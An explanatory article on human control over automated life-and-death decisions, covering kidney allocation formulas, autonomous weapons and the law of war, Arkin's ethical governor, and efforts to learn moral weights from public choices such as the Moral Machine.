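# Human control over life-and-death decisions made by automated systems, and whether moral judgement can be formalised

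## Which decisions are being delegated, and what human control can mean

Moral philosophy, the law of war, medical ethics and computer science all deal with human control over automated life-and-death decisions. People once made these decisions alone, but software now prepares or even carries them out. They include whom an army attacks, which patient receives a scarce treatment, and whom an insurer, a health service or an aid agency turns away. The two main questions are whether anyone can put the moral judgement in such decisions into a form that a machine can use, and what part a person should keep once the machine does some of the work. Judgement here means deciding what to do in a particular case by weighing the reasons that bear on it, which includes deciding whether a general rule fits the case.

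These decisions harm people in different ways. An attack harms someone outside the attacker's own group, often within minutes, and the dead cannot appeal. A transplant service that gives a kidney to one patient withholds it from another, however carefully the doctors choose. A refusal of care or aid harms by omission. The patient receives a letter, the treatment stops, and there may be no one to complain to. In all of these cases, someone has to estimate what will happen and someone has to decide what matters about it.

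### One kidney, two patients

An invented case shows how those two tasks differ. One kidney is available and two patients match it. Ana is 35 and joined the waiting list a year ago. Her doctors expect her to live 20 more years with the kidney and 8 without it, a gain of 12. Boris is 58, has waited six years and has two children at home. His doctors expect him to live 11 more years with the kidney and 4 without it, a gain of 7.

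How long each of two patients would live with a donated kidney is a factual question. A model trained on records of past transplants may predict this better than a surgeon. Only the prediction for the patient who receives the kidney can later be checked, because no one will see how long the other would have lived with it.

Whether years gained, waiting time or dependants should count, and how much, is a moral question. Suppose the hospital gives one point for each year of life gained and *w* points for each year of waiting. Ana then scores 12 + *w* and Boris 7 + 6*w*, so Boris comes first whenever *w* is greater than 1, meaning that a year on the list counts for more than a year of added life. Better prediction can change the value of *w* at which the order flips. If new data raised Boris's expected gain to 9 years, he would come first at any *w* above 0.6. But no amount of data can determine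 whether *w* ought to be 0.5 or 2, or whether dependants should count.

The split is less clean in practice than in the arithmetic. The model's builders chose to predict years of life rather than, say, years in good health, and that choice already favours some patients over others. Anyone told that software "only predicts" therefore has reason to ask what it predicts and who chose that outcome.

The other decisions divide in the same way. An insurer's software may predict that a stroke patient will be fit to go home after 14 days of rehabilitation. It is a separate question whether the insurer should stop paying on day 15, knowing that the prediction is wrong for some patients. A military analyst may estimate that a strike on an ammunition depot will kill four people in the house next door, but even a good estimate doesn't settle whether destroying the depot would justify those deaths.

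### Writing the weights down, or learning them

Formalising a judgement means stating its grounds as explicit rules, scores or constraints that a machine can apply. A hospital does this when it sets *w* at 1.5 and publishes the formula. Boris gets 16 points and Ana gets 13.5, and Ana can see exactly why she lost and dispute the number.

In learning from examples, researchers instead show people pairs of patients, record whom they would choose, and fit a model to the answers. If a respondent thinks in these terms at all, giving the kidney to Boris implies that her *w* is above 1. The next question might pair a patient who would gain 10 years and has waited 2 with one who would gain 4 and has waited 5. If she picks the first, her *w* is below 2. More pairs narrow the range further, and she never has to name a figure. This small model still yields a formula that Ana could read. A larger learned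 moral model, fitted to people's moral choices or statements with no rule written by hand, may spread what it has learned over millions of numerical parameters, with no *w* to look up.

Both methods can go wrong. People who write rules have to anticipate everything that might matter. Suppose Ana gave a kidney to her brother ten years ago and her remaining one is now failing. The formula has no term for past donation, but a doctor can notice it and stop. The hospital can add a term afterwards, but the next patient may bring something else that nobody foresaw. People who fit models to choices don't have to anticipate everything, but they need good choices to fit. If the respondents would answer differently next month, or if they favour patients who resemble themselves, the fitted weights will reproduce those flaws.

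### Solidarity

A formula for allocating kidneys also determines what members of a group owe one another. Solidarity is a group's willingness to bear burdens for members in need, and public health care, insurance pools and humanitarian aid all depend on it. Healthy people pay for sick ones, and many contributors get back less than they put in. Organ donation is a clear example, because most families who agree to donate a dead relative's kidney do not know who will receive it.

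The choice of *w* therefore reflects the group's values as well as the claims of Ana and Boris. If *w* is zero, Boris's six years on the list add nothing to his claim, and older patients in general give way to younger ones, who have more years to gain. If *w* is high, the group treats waiting as a burden it should compensate for. When the group refuses someone care, its other members stop paying for that person. Contributors can accept that a prediction is accurate and still object to the terms on which the scheme would help them.

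This bond is missing in war, because the person at risk from an attack does not belong to the attacker's pool and has contributed nothing to it. Any protection they have must come from law or from the attackers' conscience.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of control distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person can only interrupt. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) illustrates these with a pistol, which fires only when someone pulls the trigger; a car on cruise control, whose driver can take over; and a sentry gun that shoots at whatever moves in its zone. An insurer could use the same software in all three ways: a doctor signs every refusal, refusals go out unless a doctor stops them, or refusals go out without a doctor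 seeing them.

The military example of the out-of-the-loop case is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, describes how these weapons work in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it strikes when the measurements match a stored "target profile". The weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and a landmine meets the definition. A remotely operated drone may not meet it, because its operator may still make every decision about targets and force, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews explains.

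Phalanx, the gun that the US Navy mounts on ships to destroy incoming missiles, shows how loosely the loop vocabulary fits real weapons. The ICRC describes close-in weapon systems such as Phalanx as human-supervised, because the user can cancel or suspend an attack. *Warfare* puts Phalanx out of the loop, because a human is so much less able than the machine to monitor and react. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ over whether the power to interrupt an attack counts as control when hardly anyone could use it in time. The US military's directive on the subject avoids the problem by expressly including operator-supervised weapons in its category of autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Even so, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need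 an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the narrower terms.

A decision-support system is software that recommends a target, a ranking or a refusal, but leaves the formal decision to a person. One military example is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian article drawing on Reuters, describes how Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and other sensors to identify enemy vehicles, buildings and weapons stores. Palantir says the software does not make decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

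*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported a Pentagon official's statement that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. Another official credited Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. The average does not show how long anyone looked at each target, since many officers can work in parallel. The user and target counts both come from officials who were promoting the system. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed earlier US strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI into targeting. It found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm. The increase does not prove that the software caused the deaths, but it does not support the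 claim that such tools make war more careful.

The two kinds of system differ in when the person judges. A Maven user can look at a particular building on a particular day. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know what will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The ICRC argues that this person must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The hospital is in much the same position when it fixes *w* before it knows which patients will come. By contrast, software that ranks patients for a kidney is formally a decision-support system as long as a surgeon accepts or declines each offer.

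However, a person can formally approve a decision without having much control over it. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* lists decision-support systems beside autonomous weapons as a significant risk, partly because people may rely too heavily on the software's output. For this reason, campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control", which would require people to keep substantive, not just formal, control over a system's critical decisions.

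US policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, noted that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that the policy does not contain. US doctrine is moving towards a human on the loop. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 describes humans initiating actions in current practice and foresees systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future.

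### Three rules of war

Whoever controls a weapon has to apply three rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war.

- **Distinction:** attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They must also spare fighters who have surrendered or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless.
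- **Proportionality:** an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be, in the wording that Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, give for the customary rule, "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- **Precautions:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules.

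The split between prediction and value also appears in these rules, though unevenly. Proportionality has the same form as the kidney problem. It requires an estimate of deaths and an estimate of advantage, and the word "excessive" takes the place of the hospital's *w*. *The principle of proportionality*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, calls it one of the hardest rules to apply because the two things being weighed have so little to do with each other. Some researchers have nevertheless tried to compute proportionality.

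Distinction is mostly a matter of recognition when the target is a warship or a fighter jet, but the ICRC gives harder examples. A utility truck carrying enemy soldiers may have the same outline as one full of fleeing civilians, and a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it. Better sensors might help with the truck, but the soldier's case depends on his intent, which an observer has to infer from the situation around him. Precautions depend on what is "feasible", and judging feasibility again requires someone to weigh civilian lives against military needs.

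### What the person is for

Most parties to the debate want a person involved in these decisions, but for different reasons. NDTV reported that Anthropic, an AI company whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon because the company insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If machines became better than soldiers at telling surrendering troops from attacking ones, this reason for human control would become a reason for removing the human. Similarly, a surgeon whose survival estimates are worse than a model's adds only error by overruling the model.

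The ICRC holds that deciding whether an attack is lawful requires an assessment of context and values that resists reduction to a formula. If that is right, no improvement in accuracy would be enough, because a machine that matched human verdicts in every test would still not have judged anything. A person who merely confirmed its output would not have supplied the missing judgement either.

The same paper also insists that people remain accountable for the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out. That reason for human control could still hold even if machines judged superbly. If Boris loses, he may want not only a correct ranking but also a doctor who understands why he lost, had the power to decide otherwise, and will take his questions.

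Views on human control differ over why a human is needed, which terms like "human in the loop" don't specify. Each reason calls for a different person in a different place. Some hold that machines judge badly, which calls for a checker who catches errors. Others hold that machines cannot judge at all, which calls for a judge who decides the case afresh. Still others hold that someone must answer for the decision, which calls for an official who can explain it and bear the consequences.

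## The view that moral rules can be written down for a machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes that an armed robot could follow the law of war more reliably than soldiers do. Part of his case is that states have already written down many of the rules. Treaties, manuals and the rules of engagement that commanders issue for a mission state what soldiers may not do, and soldiers learn them as rules. Arkin told the website Robohub that his group works largely from first-order predicate logic, a standard formal language for statements about things and their properties. He said the logic need not be deep because many of the rules are explicit.

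Explicit rules are also much easier to check than a large learned moral model. Engineers can test them before anyone is at risk, lawyers can read them, and investigators can find the rule that allowed a bad strike.

### The ethical governor

Between 2007 and 2009, Arkin and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots and built a prototype in simulation, with US Army funding. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine's speed within safe bounds. According to Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008), Arkin described the set of all lethal responses a robot could make, then devised constraints to separate the permissible ones from the rest. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, and the governor sits between that software and the weapon.

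1. **Identification.** The sensors assign each object a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a degree of certainty. People decide before the mission how certain the robot must be. Below that level it may not fire, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
2. **Prohibitions.** Each prohibition is a logical statement that comes out true or false. One of them amounts to "the robot has identified the target, and the target is close to a cultural landmark". A single true prohibition blocks the attack.
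3. **Obligation.** The absence of a prohibition is not enough. At least one active rule must require force, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged". The magazine Communications of the ACM describes this as a "human-generated obligation", so the robot cannot supply its own reason to attack.
4. **Civilian harm.** The software searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders and buildings. It then checks the remaining harm against a table of what is acceptable for a target of that importance.
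5. **Release or veto.** If the proposal passes every check, the robot fires. Otherwise it continues its mission without firing and reports which rule stopped it.

The system keeps the laws of war in a permanent store and the rules for a particular mission in a temporary one. Changing the laws of war takes special two-key permission. A separate component, the "responsibility advisor", gives the operator an override to stop the robot.

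Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on two simulated drone missions. In the first, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a cemetery inside the zone where it may attack. The governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The software finds a point where the drone can release a 500-pound bomb and spare both buildings. The governor allows the attack even though it may kill the people in the taxi.

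The software contains no rule about mourning, although the first result looks like respect for mourners. If the soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field, none of the prohibitions the team listed for the mission would have protected them, and the law of war might not have either. The governor enforces the law and the orders that people have entered, so any mercy beyond these would need its own rule.

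The taxi passengers die because of the table in the fourth step. It rates targets from 1 to 5 for military necessity and sets the civilian harm permitted at each level: none at level 1, "low" at level 2, "medium" at levels 3 and 4, and "high" at level 5. The team described these entries as purely hypothetical, so an army that wanted to use the governor would have to fill in the table itself.

Arkin told Robohub that his group had also developed a version of the governor for health care. The basic design suits some medical decisions better than others. When the governor rejects an attack, the robot does not fire. This is usually the safer error, although a convoy that escapes may go on to shell a village. Software that allocates a kidney has no such fallback, because withholding the kidney from two patients would help neither, so its rules have to rank patients as well as forbid some choices.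 An insurer could use the veto more directly, by letting the software refuse payment only if no prohibition applies and otherwise continuing to pay. If patients instead got nothing until a rule required payment, the same design would protect the insurer's budget rather than its patients.

### Soldiers as the standard of comparison

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency under stress to bend new information to fit what they expect. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The legal scholars Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) recount in *Out of the loop* that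 the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing while the crew believed it was descending to attack.

His main evidence on soldiers comes from a US Army mental-health survey in Iraq. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, the survey team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006. About 10% reported hitting or kicking a noncombatant, or damaging Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought they owed noncombatants dignity and respect. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* gives the same two figures. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life or to obtain important information about insurgents, and 17% thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Soldiers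 with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

Arkin also reports that 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, which leaves 55% of soldiers who would. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, put the share of soldiers who would report at only 44% in the same survey. The two figures conflict, but by either figure many soldiers would not commit themselves to reporting a comrade.

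The survey gives good reason to doubt that a human presence guarantees humane conduct, but it is weaker support for armed robots. It measured little about how often soldiers choose the wrong target, which is a different failure from kicking a civilian or wrecking a house. Arkin also compares the recorded behaviour of soldiers with the hoped-for behaviour of a machine. His own list of "daunting" unsolved problems includes turning the law into a form machines can use and making perception good enough to tell combatants from noncombatants.

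Human conduct can improve too. Warner and colleagues studied an American brigade in Iraq whose officers used clips from war films to lead discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about ethical dilemmas. Among the soldiers surveyed, the share reporting unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% three months afterwards, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The researchers surveyed separate random samples before and after and had no untrained comparison group, so other changes during the deployment may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result weakens Arkin's conclusion that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to follow the law of war in combat.

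Some of the causes of war crimes that Arkin lists, such as unclear orders and pressure for a high body count, come from commanders. Commanders would also approve the robot's rules, and a robot that feels no anger would apply lax rules as reliably as strict ones.

### What formulas do better than experts

Psychology has older and better evidence that explicit procedures can outperform trained people. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a forecast from the same information about a person. In the clinical method an expert considers the information and reaches a conclusion, while in the mechanical method an equation combines the information. Meehl's work prompted decades of further comparisons, in which the equations have done very well.

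*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, reviewed 136 studies and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical method, which relies on an expert's informal judgement. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on human health and behaviour, found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reports a count in which the clinical method was more accurate in no more than 5% of the 136 studies. People are generally good at gathering information, so the experts' weakness seems to lie in how they combine it.

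These studies compare the accuracy of forecasting methods, which requires an outcome to check the forecasts against, such as whether a patient relapsed. The results therefore apply to estimates of how long Boris would live with a new kidney, or how many people are likely to be in a house when a bomb falls, but not to the choice of *w*. People can count the dead after an attack, but no later event will show whether the expected deaths were excessive. A commander who has read Meehl should think twice before overruling a casualty estimate on a hunch, but will still have to decide how many casualties to accept without Meehl's help.

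### How armed forces estimate civilian harm

Armed forces already use a formal procedure for much of the forecasting of civilian casualties. In the "collateral damage estimate methodology" that Schmitt and Thurnher describe, staff estimate the number of casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, what the nearby buildings are made of and how likely it is that civilians are inside.

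That estimate determines who may approve the attack. The more civilian harm the staff expect, the more senior the approving officer has to be. The officer still has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage, because an attack below a casualty threshold can be unlawful if the target hardly matters, and one above it can be lawful if the target matters a great deal. Armies can also use such numbers as allowances for how many civilians an attack may kill, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender, a system that marks suspected militants as targets.

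An attack's legality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. If a commander reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the strike unforeseeably causes fifteen, the attack is lawful as long as five would not have been excessive. A good forecasting procedure is therefore valuable, and Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that engineers could build one into an autonomous weapon.

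Schmitt and Thurnher see more difficulty with military advantage, because it depends on the situation. Destroying a command post early in a war brings a greater advantage than destroying it when the enemy is close to defeat. A tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front. The law has no accepted definition of "excessive", and they point out that attackers cannot settle the matter by comparing the number of dead civilians with the number of enemy fighters put out of action.

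### The ammunition depot, with numbers

Suppose the ammunition depot from the earlier example holds 600 rockets, and four people live next door. The attacker can use a large bomb or a small missile. Analysts expect the bomb to destroy 540 rockets and kill all four neighbours, and the missile to destroy 360 rockets and kill one.

To automate the decision, a programmer also needs a number *k*, the number of rockets that the attack must destroy for each civilian death it is expected to cause. The bomb destroys 135 rockets per expected death and the missile 360.

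| Value of *k* | Large bomb (135 per death) | Small missile (360 per death) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | permitted | permitted |
| 200 | forbidden | permitted |
| 400 | forbidden | forbidden |

Better information can change a verdict in this table. If surveillance shows that two of the neighbours are away that night, the bomb's expected toll falls to two, its ratio rises to 270, and it becomes permissible at a *k* of 200. But somebody has to choose *k*, because no sensor or casualty record contains it.

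The programmer might try to get rid of *k* by measuring both sides in lives. Suppose that, on average, every 100 rockets the enemy fires kill one person. Destroying 540 rockets then saves 5.4 lives and kills four people, so the bomb seems justified. This calculation still depends on a moral judgement, because it sets *k* at 100 by counting every life equally. If the enemy aims its rockets at soldiers, someone may object that soldiers accept risks that the neighbours never accepted. Counting each soldier's life as half a civilian's reduces the benefit to 2.7, which is the same as setting *k* at 200, and the bomb becomes impermissible. The conversion also leaves out advantages, such as holding a bridge for a day, that have no obvious equivalent in lives.

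Even with *k* fixed at 100, the rule is incomplete. Both weapons pass, but the bomb destroys only 180 more rockets than the missile and kills three more people, or 60 rockets for each additional death. The duty of precaution requires attackers to choose means that keep civilian harm low, so a programmer must also decide whether *k* applies to the whole attack or to the difference between the two weapons.

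Distinction also requires a number, the level of certainty at which a weapon may fire. If a sensor's certainty figures are reliable, a weapon that fires on targets identified with 95% certainty will be wrong about one in twenty of them. At 99% it will be wrong about one in a hundred, but it will hold fire on more real enemies. Schmitt (2013) accepts that attackers may tolerate more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a calm area, and expects setting the threshold to be harder than computing the doubt.

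Formalisation is still useful. A commander who has to write down *k* can no longer rely on the vague word "excessive", and others can ask why *k* is 100 in one valley and 200 in the next. Publishing *w* opens the hospital's decisions to the same scrutiny. But while patients can read the hospital's formula and campaign to change it, an army is unlikely to publish *k*, because its enemy could use the figure to work out how many civilians to place beside a depot.

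### Setting the threshold in advance

Human Rights Watch, a critic of autonomous weapons, has argued that proportionality "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that no one could program a robot to reproduce the human judgement involved. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that it doesn't have to, because a commander can judge beforehand that destroying a tank generally justifies no more than a certain level of civilian harm, and the weapon then applies that limit.

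They concede that choosing the limit would be very subjective. But the law already leaves commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment", so the figure must be reasonable but need not be exact. Because the value of a target varies so much, they say, the limit must be either very conservative or adjustable to the situation. They suggest that one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity fighting. If the fighting is too light to justify even one civilian death, the commander should not deploy a weapon with a fixed limit.

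Schmitt adds that software could adjust the limit during a mission. It might allow more harm when it detects a concentration of tanks, which pose a greater threat together, and less when a tank is driving away from the front. He admits that such algorithms would probably not cover everything that can happen in a war, but says the same is true of a soldier in a confusing fight, and that the law holds both to a standard of reasonableness.

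This reply meets the demand for exactness well but copes less well with change. Suppose a commander sets the limit at one civilian per tank at dawn, and by noon the enemy brigade is negotiating its surrender. The software lowers the limit for tanks that are driving home, but one tank has broken down and still points towards the front. Destroying it would now achieve almost nothing, yet its limit stays at one because the software has no term for negotiations. The programmers can add such a term, though some philosophers hold that no rule can settle its own application, in which case there will always be further cases that the software's rules fail to settle. A radio link would let the commander lower the limit directly, provided the enemy has not jammed it and the update arrives in time.

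A soldier might also miss the significance of the negotiations, but one who hears about them can recognise that the morning's orders no longer fit the situation, even if nobody mentioned surrender when giving them. Schmitt's comparison with a confused soldier leaves out that ability.

A commander could avoid the problem by setting the limit on civilian deaths at zero. No one would then have to weigh civilian deaths against the target's value, and the limit could not become too generous if that value later fell. But the weapon would not fire on a tank that was shelling a town if a single truck driver stood too close to the tank. A strict limit would also forbid an attack if there were a 3% chance that someone was asleep in a barn beside the target, and on land some such chance nearly always exists. A usable limit therefore has to allow some risk, and a person has to choose how much.

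Advance limits therefore work best where little can change between the decision and the strike, as on a short mission in a small area with few civilians, against objects such as warships. These conditions restrict the use of autonomous weapons but do not rule it out. *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2015), a reply to the lawyer Sebastian Wuschka, agrees with him that armies cannot at present delegate the proportionality analysis to a machine, but disputes his conclusion that using such weapons must therefore be unlawful. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also defends their legality, based on when, where and under what limits commanders may use them. Neither defence depends on a machine that can weigh lives against military advantage, because the commander does the weighing and the machine operates within the resulting limits.

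Hospitals can manage more easily with rules written in advance, because they have time. A transplant service can review its allocation score every year, and when an unforeseen case such as Ana's past donation comes up, a doctor can often pause the process before anyone is harmed. An insurer that sends out refusals automatically gives up that advantage, even though medical decisions don't have to be made that quickly.

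Robots of Arkin's generation could not follow orders in ordinary language, so engineers had to translate the law into logical statements or into restricted languages that both people and machines could process. Language models take plain English as input, which could remove much of that work. A programmer could give one the text of the proportionality rule and a description of the depot, and it would return a verdict without anyone entering *k*. The verdict would still imply a minimum number of rockets per death. That minimum would come from what the model learned in training, and no commander would have chosen it or could look it up.

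## The view that moral judgement can be learned from people's choices

Arkin's table of acceptable harm and Schmitt's advance limits both require someone to specify how much one consideration counts against another. Several groups of computer scientists have proposed learning these weights from many people's choices instead, so that nobody has to pick *w* or *k* or settle which moral theory is correct. The best-known studies concern self-driving cars and kidney allocation, but the method could in principle also produce a number for the ammunition depot case.

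### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their partners launched a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories.

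Each session had 13 dilemmas. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 types that included a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. The site varied nine factors: species, number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. Because these factors varied between dilemmas, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, so they saved the young about three times in four.

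The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to favour women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. About 493,000 visitors answered questions about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference.

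The strength of these preferences varied by country, and the researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a "Western" one of North America and much of Europe. It was strongest in a "Southern" cluster of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French influence. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more.

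Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. The site also told them for certain who would die, which no real car could know. Awad and colleagues noted that the preference for saving children conflicts with German guidelines that forbid weighing victims' age. They argued that a government should at least know when its rules will offend the public, but did not ask lawmakers to copy the results.

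### Letting models of the voters vote

Some of the same researchers turned the answers into a decision procedure. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors. For each visitor, they estimated a weight for each of 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of pregnant women or whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. An outcome's score for that visitor is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The model includes random variation, so a visitor usually, but not always, picks the higher-scoring outcome.

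A car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the team averaged their weights into a single set. The car would choose whichever available outcome scored highest under those weights. The team proved that if preferences follow this averaged model, most common voting rules would accept the same outcome as a winner, so the car does not need to run a vote. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) examines which properties a voting rule for such systems should have.

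Averaging people's weights can produce a different decision from counting their votes. Suppose a car must kill either four jaywalkers or one person who is crossing legally. Three voters each give a life a weight of 1. Two of them add 0.5 for crossing legally, and the third adds 11. The first two score the jaywalkers at 4 and the legal pedestrian at 1.5, so they would spare the jaywalkers. But the average bonus for crossing legally is 4, which raises the legal pedestrian's score to 5. The car therefore kills the four jaywalkers, although two of the three voters would have spared them. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines this averaging and the wider question of whose values such a system represents.

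Reversals like this were rare in the Moral Machine data. The averaged model picked the same outcome as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two possible outcomes, and in 95.1% with ten. These figures cover only the averaging step. Noothigattu and colleagues could not check the result against a real vote by the visitors, each of whom had given only about 14 answers. When they simulated voters whose true weights they knew, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

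### Scoring patients in a kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would donate one but is not a medical match. In a kidney exchange, the donor in each such pair gives to the patient in another. With many pairs, staff cannot search all the possible combinations by hand, so software looks for the set of trades that produces the most transplants, and sometimes several sets tie.

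Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used the public's choices to break these ties. They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four traits that should count in allocating kidneys and four that should not. Age came up 80 times as a trait that should count, health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, general health 44 times and dependants 18 times. The researchers kept the first three and gave each two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values combine into eight profiles, which form 28 possible pairs. A second group of 289 people chose who should get the only kidney in each pair, making 8,092 choices in total.

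The team converted these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every profile receives a positive score *s*, and the probability that a randomly selected respondent prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with three patients and 100 respondents for each pair. Suppose 63 choose the first patient over the second, 72 choose the first over the third, and 58 choose the second over the third. If the first patient's score is 1, the second patient's score *s* must satisfy 1 / (1 + *s*) = 0.63, so *s* is 0.59. The same calculation gives the third patient 0.39. But those scores imply that 60% would choose the second patient over the third, and only 58% did. Because there are three results and only two scores left to adjust, the program uses compromise scores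 of 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64%, 71% and 59%.

For the real survey the scores came out as follows.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
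| 70, rarely drinks, past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

For the young heavy drinker and the old light drinker in the third and fourth rows, the formula gives 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), so about 60% of respondents should prefer the younger patient.

The scores measure how widely people agree, not how much they think is at stake. The top score is more than four times the second because about 81% of respondents would choose the first patient. If all of them thought she had an only very slightly better claim, they would all choose her, and the ratio of the two scores would grow without limit. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that the young one is worth nine times as much.

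Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of trades with the highest total score among those that reach that number. Suppose one pair could trade with either of two others, whose patients are the young heavy drinker and the old light drinker. Each trade would produce two transplants, and the first pair's score is the same in both, so the software compares 0.103 with 0.070 and picks the younger patient. It would do so every time, even though respondents split 60–40. If another set of trades produced three transplants, the software would choose it regardless of the scores, because nobody had asked the respondents to weigh one patient against two.

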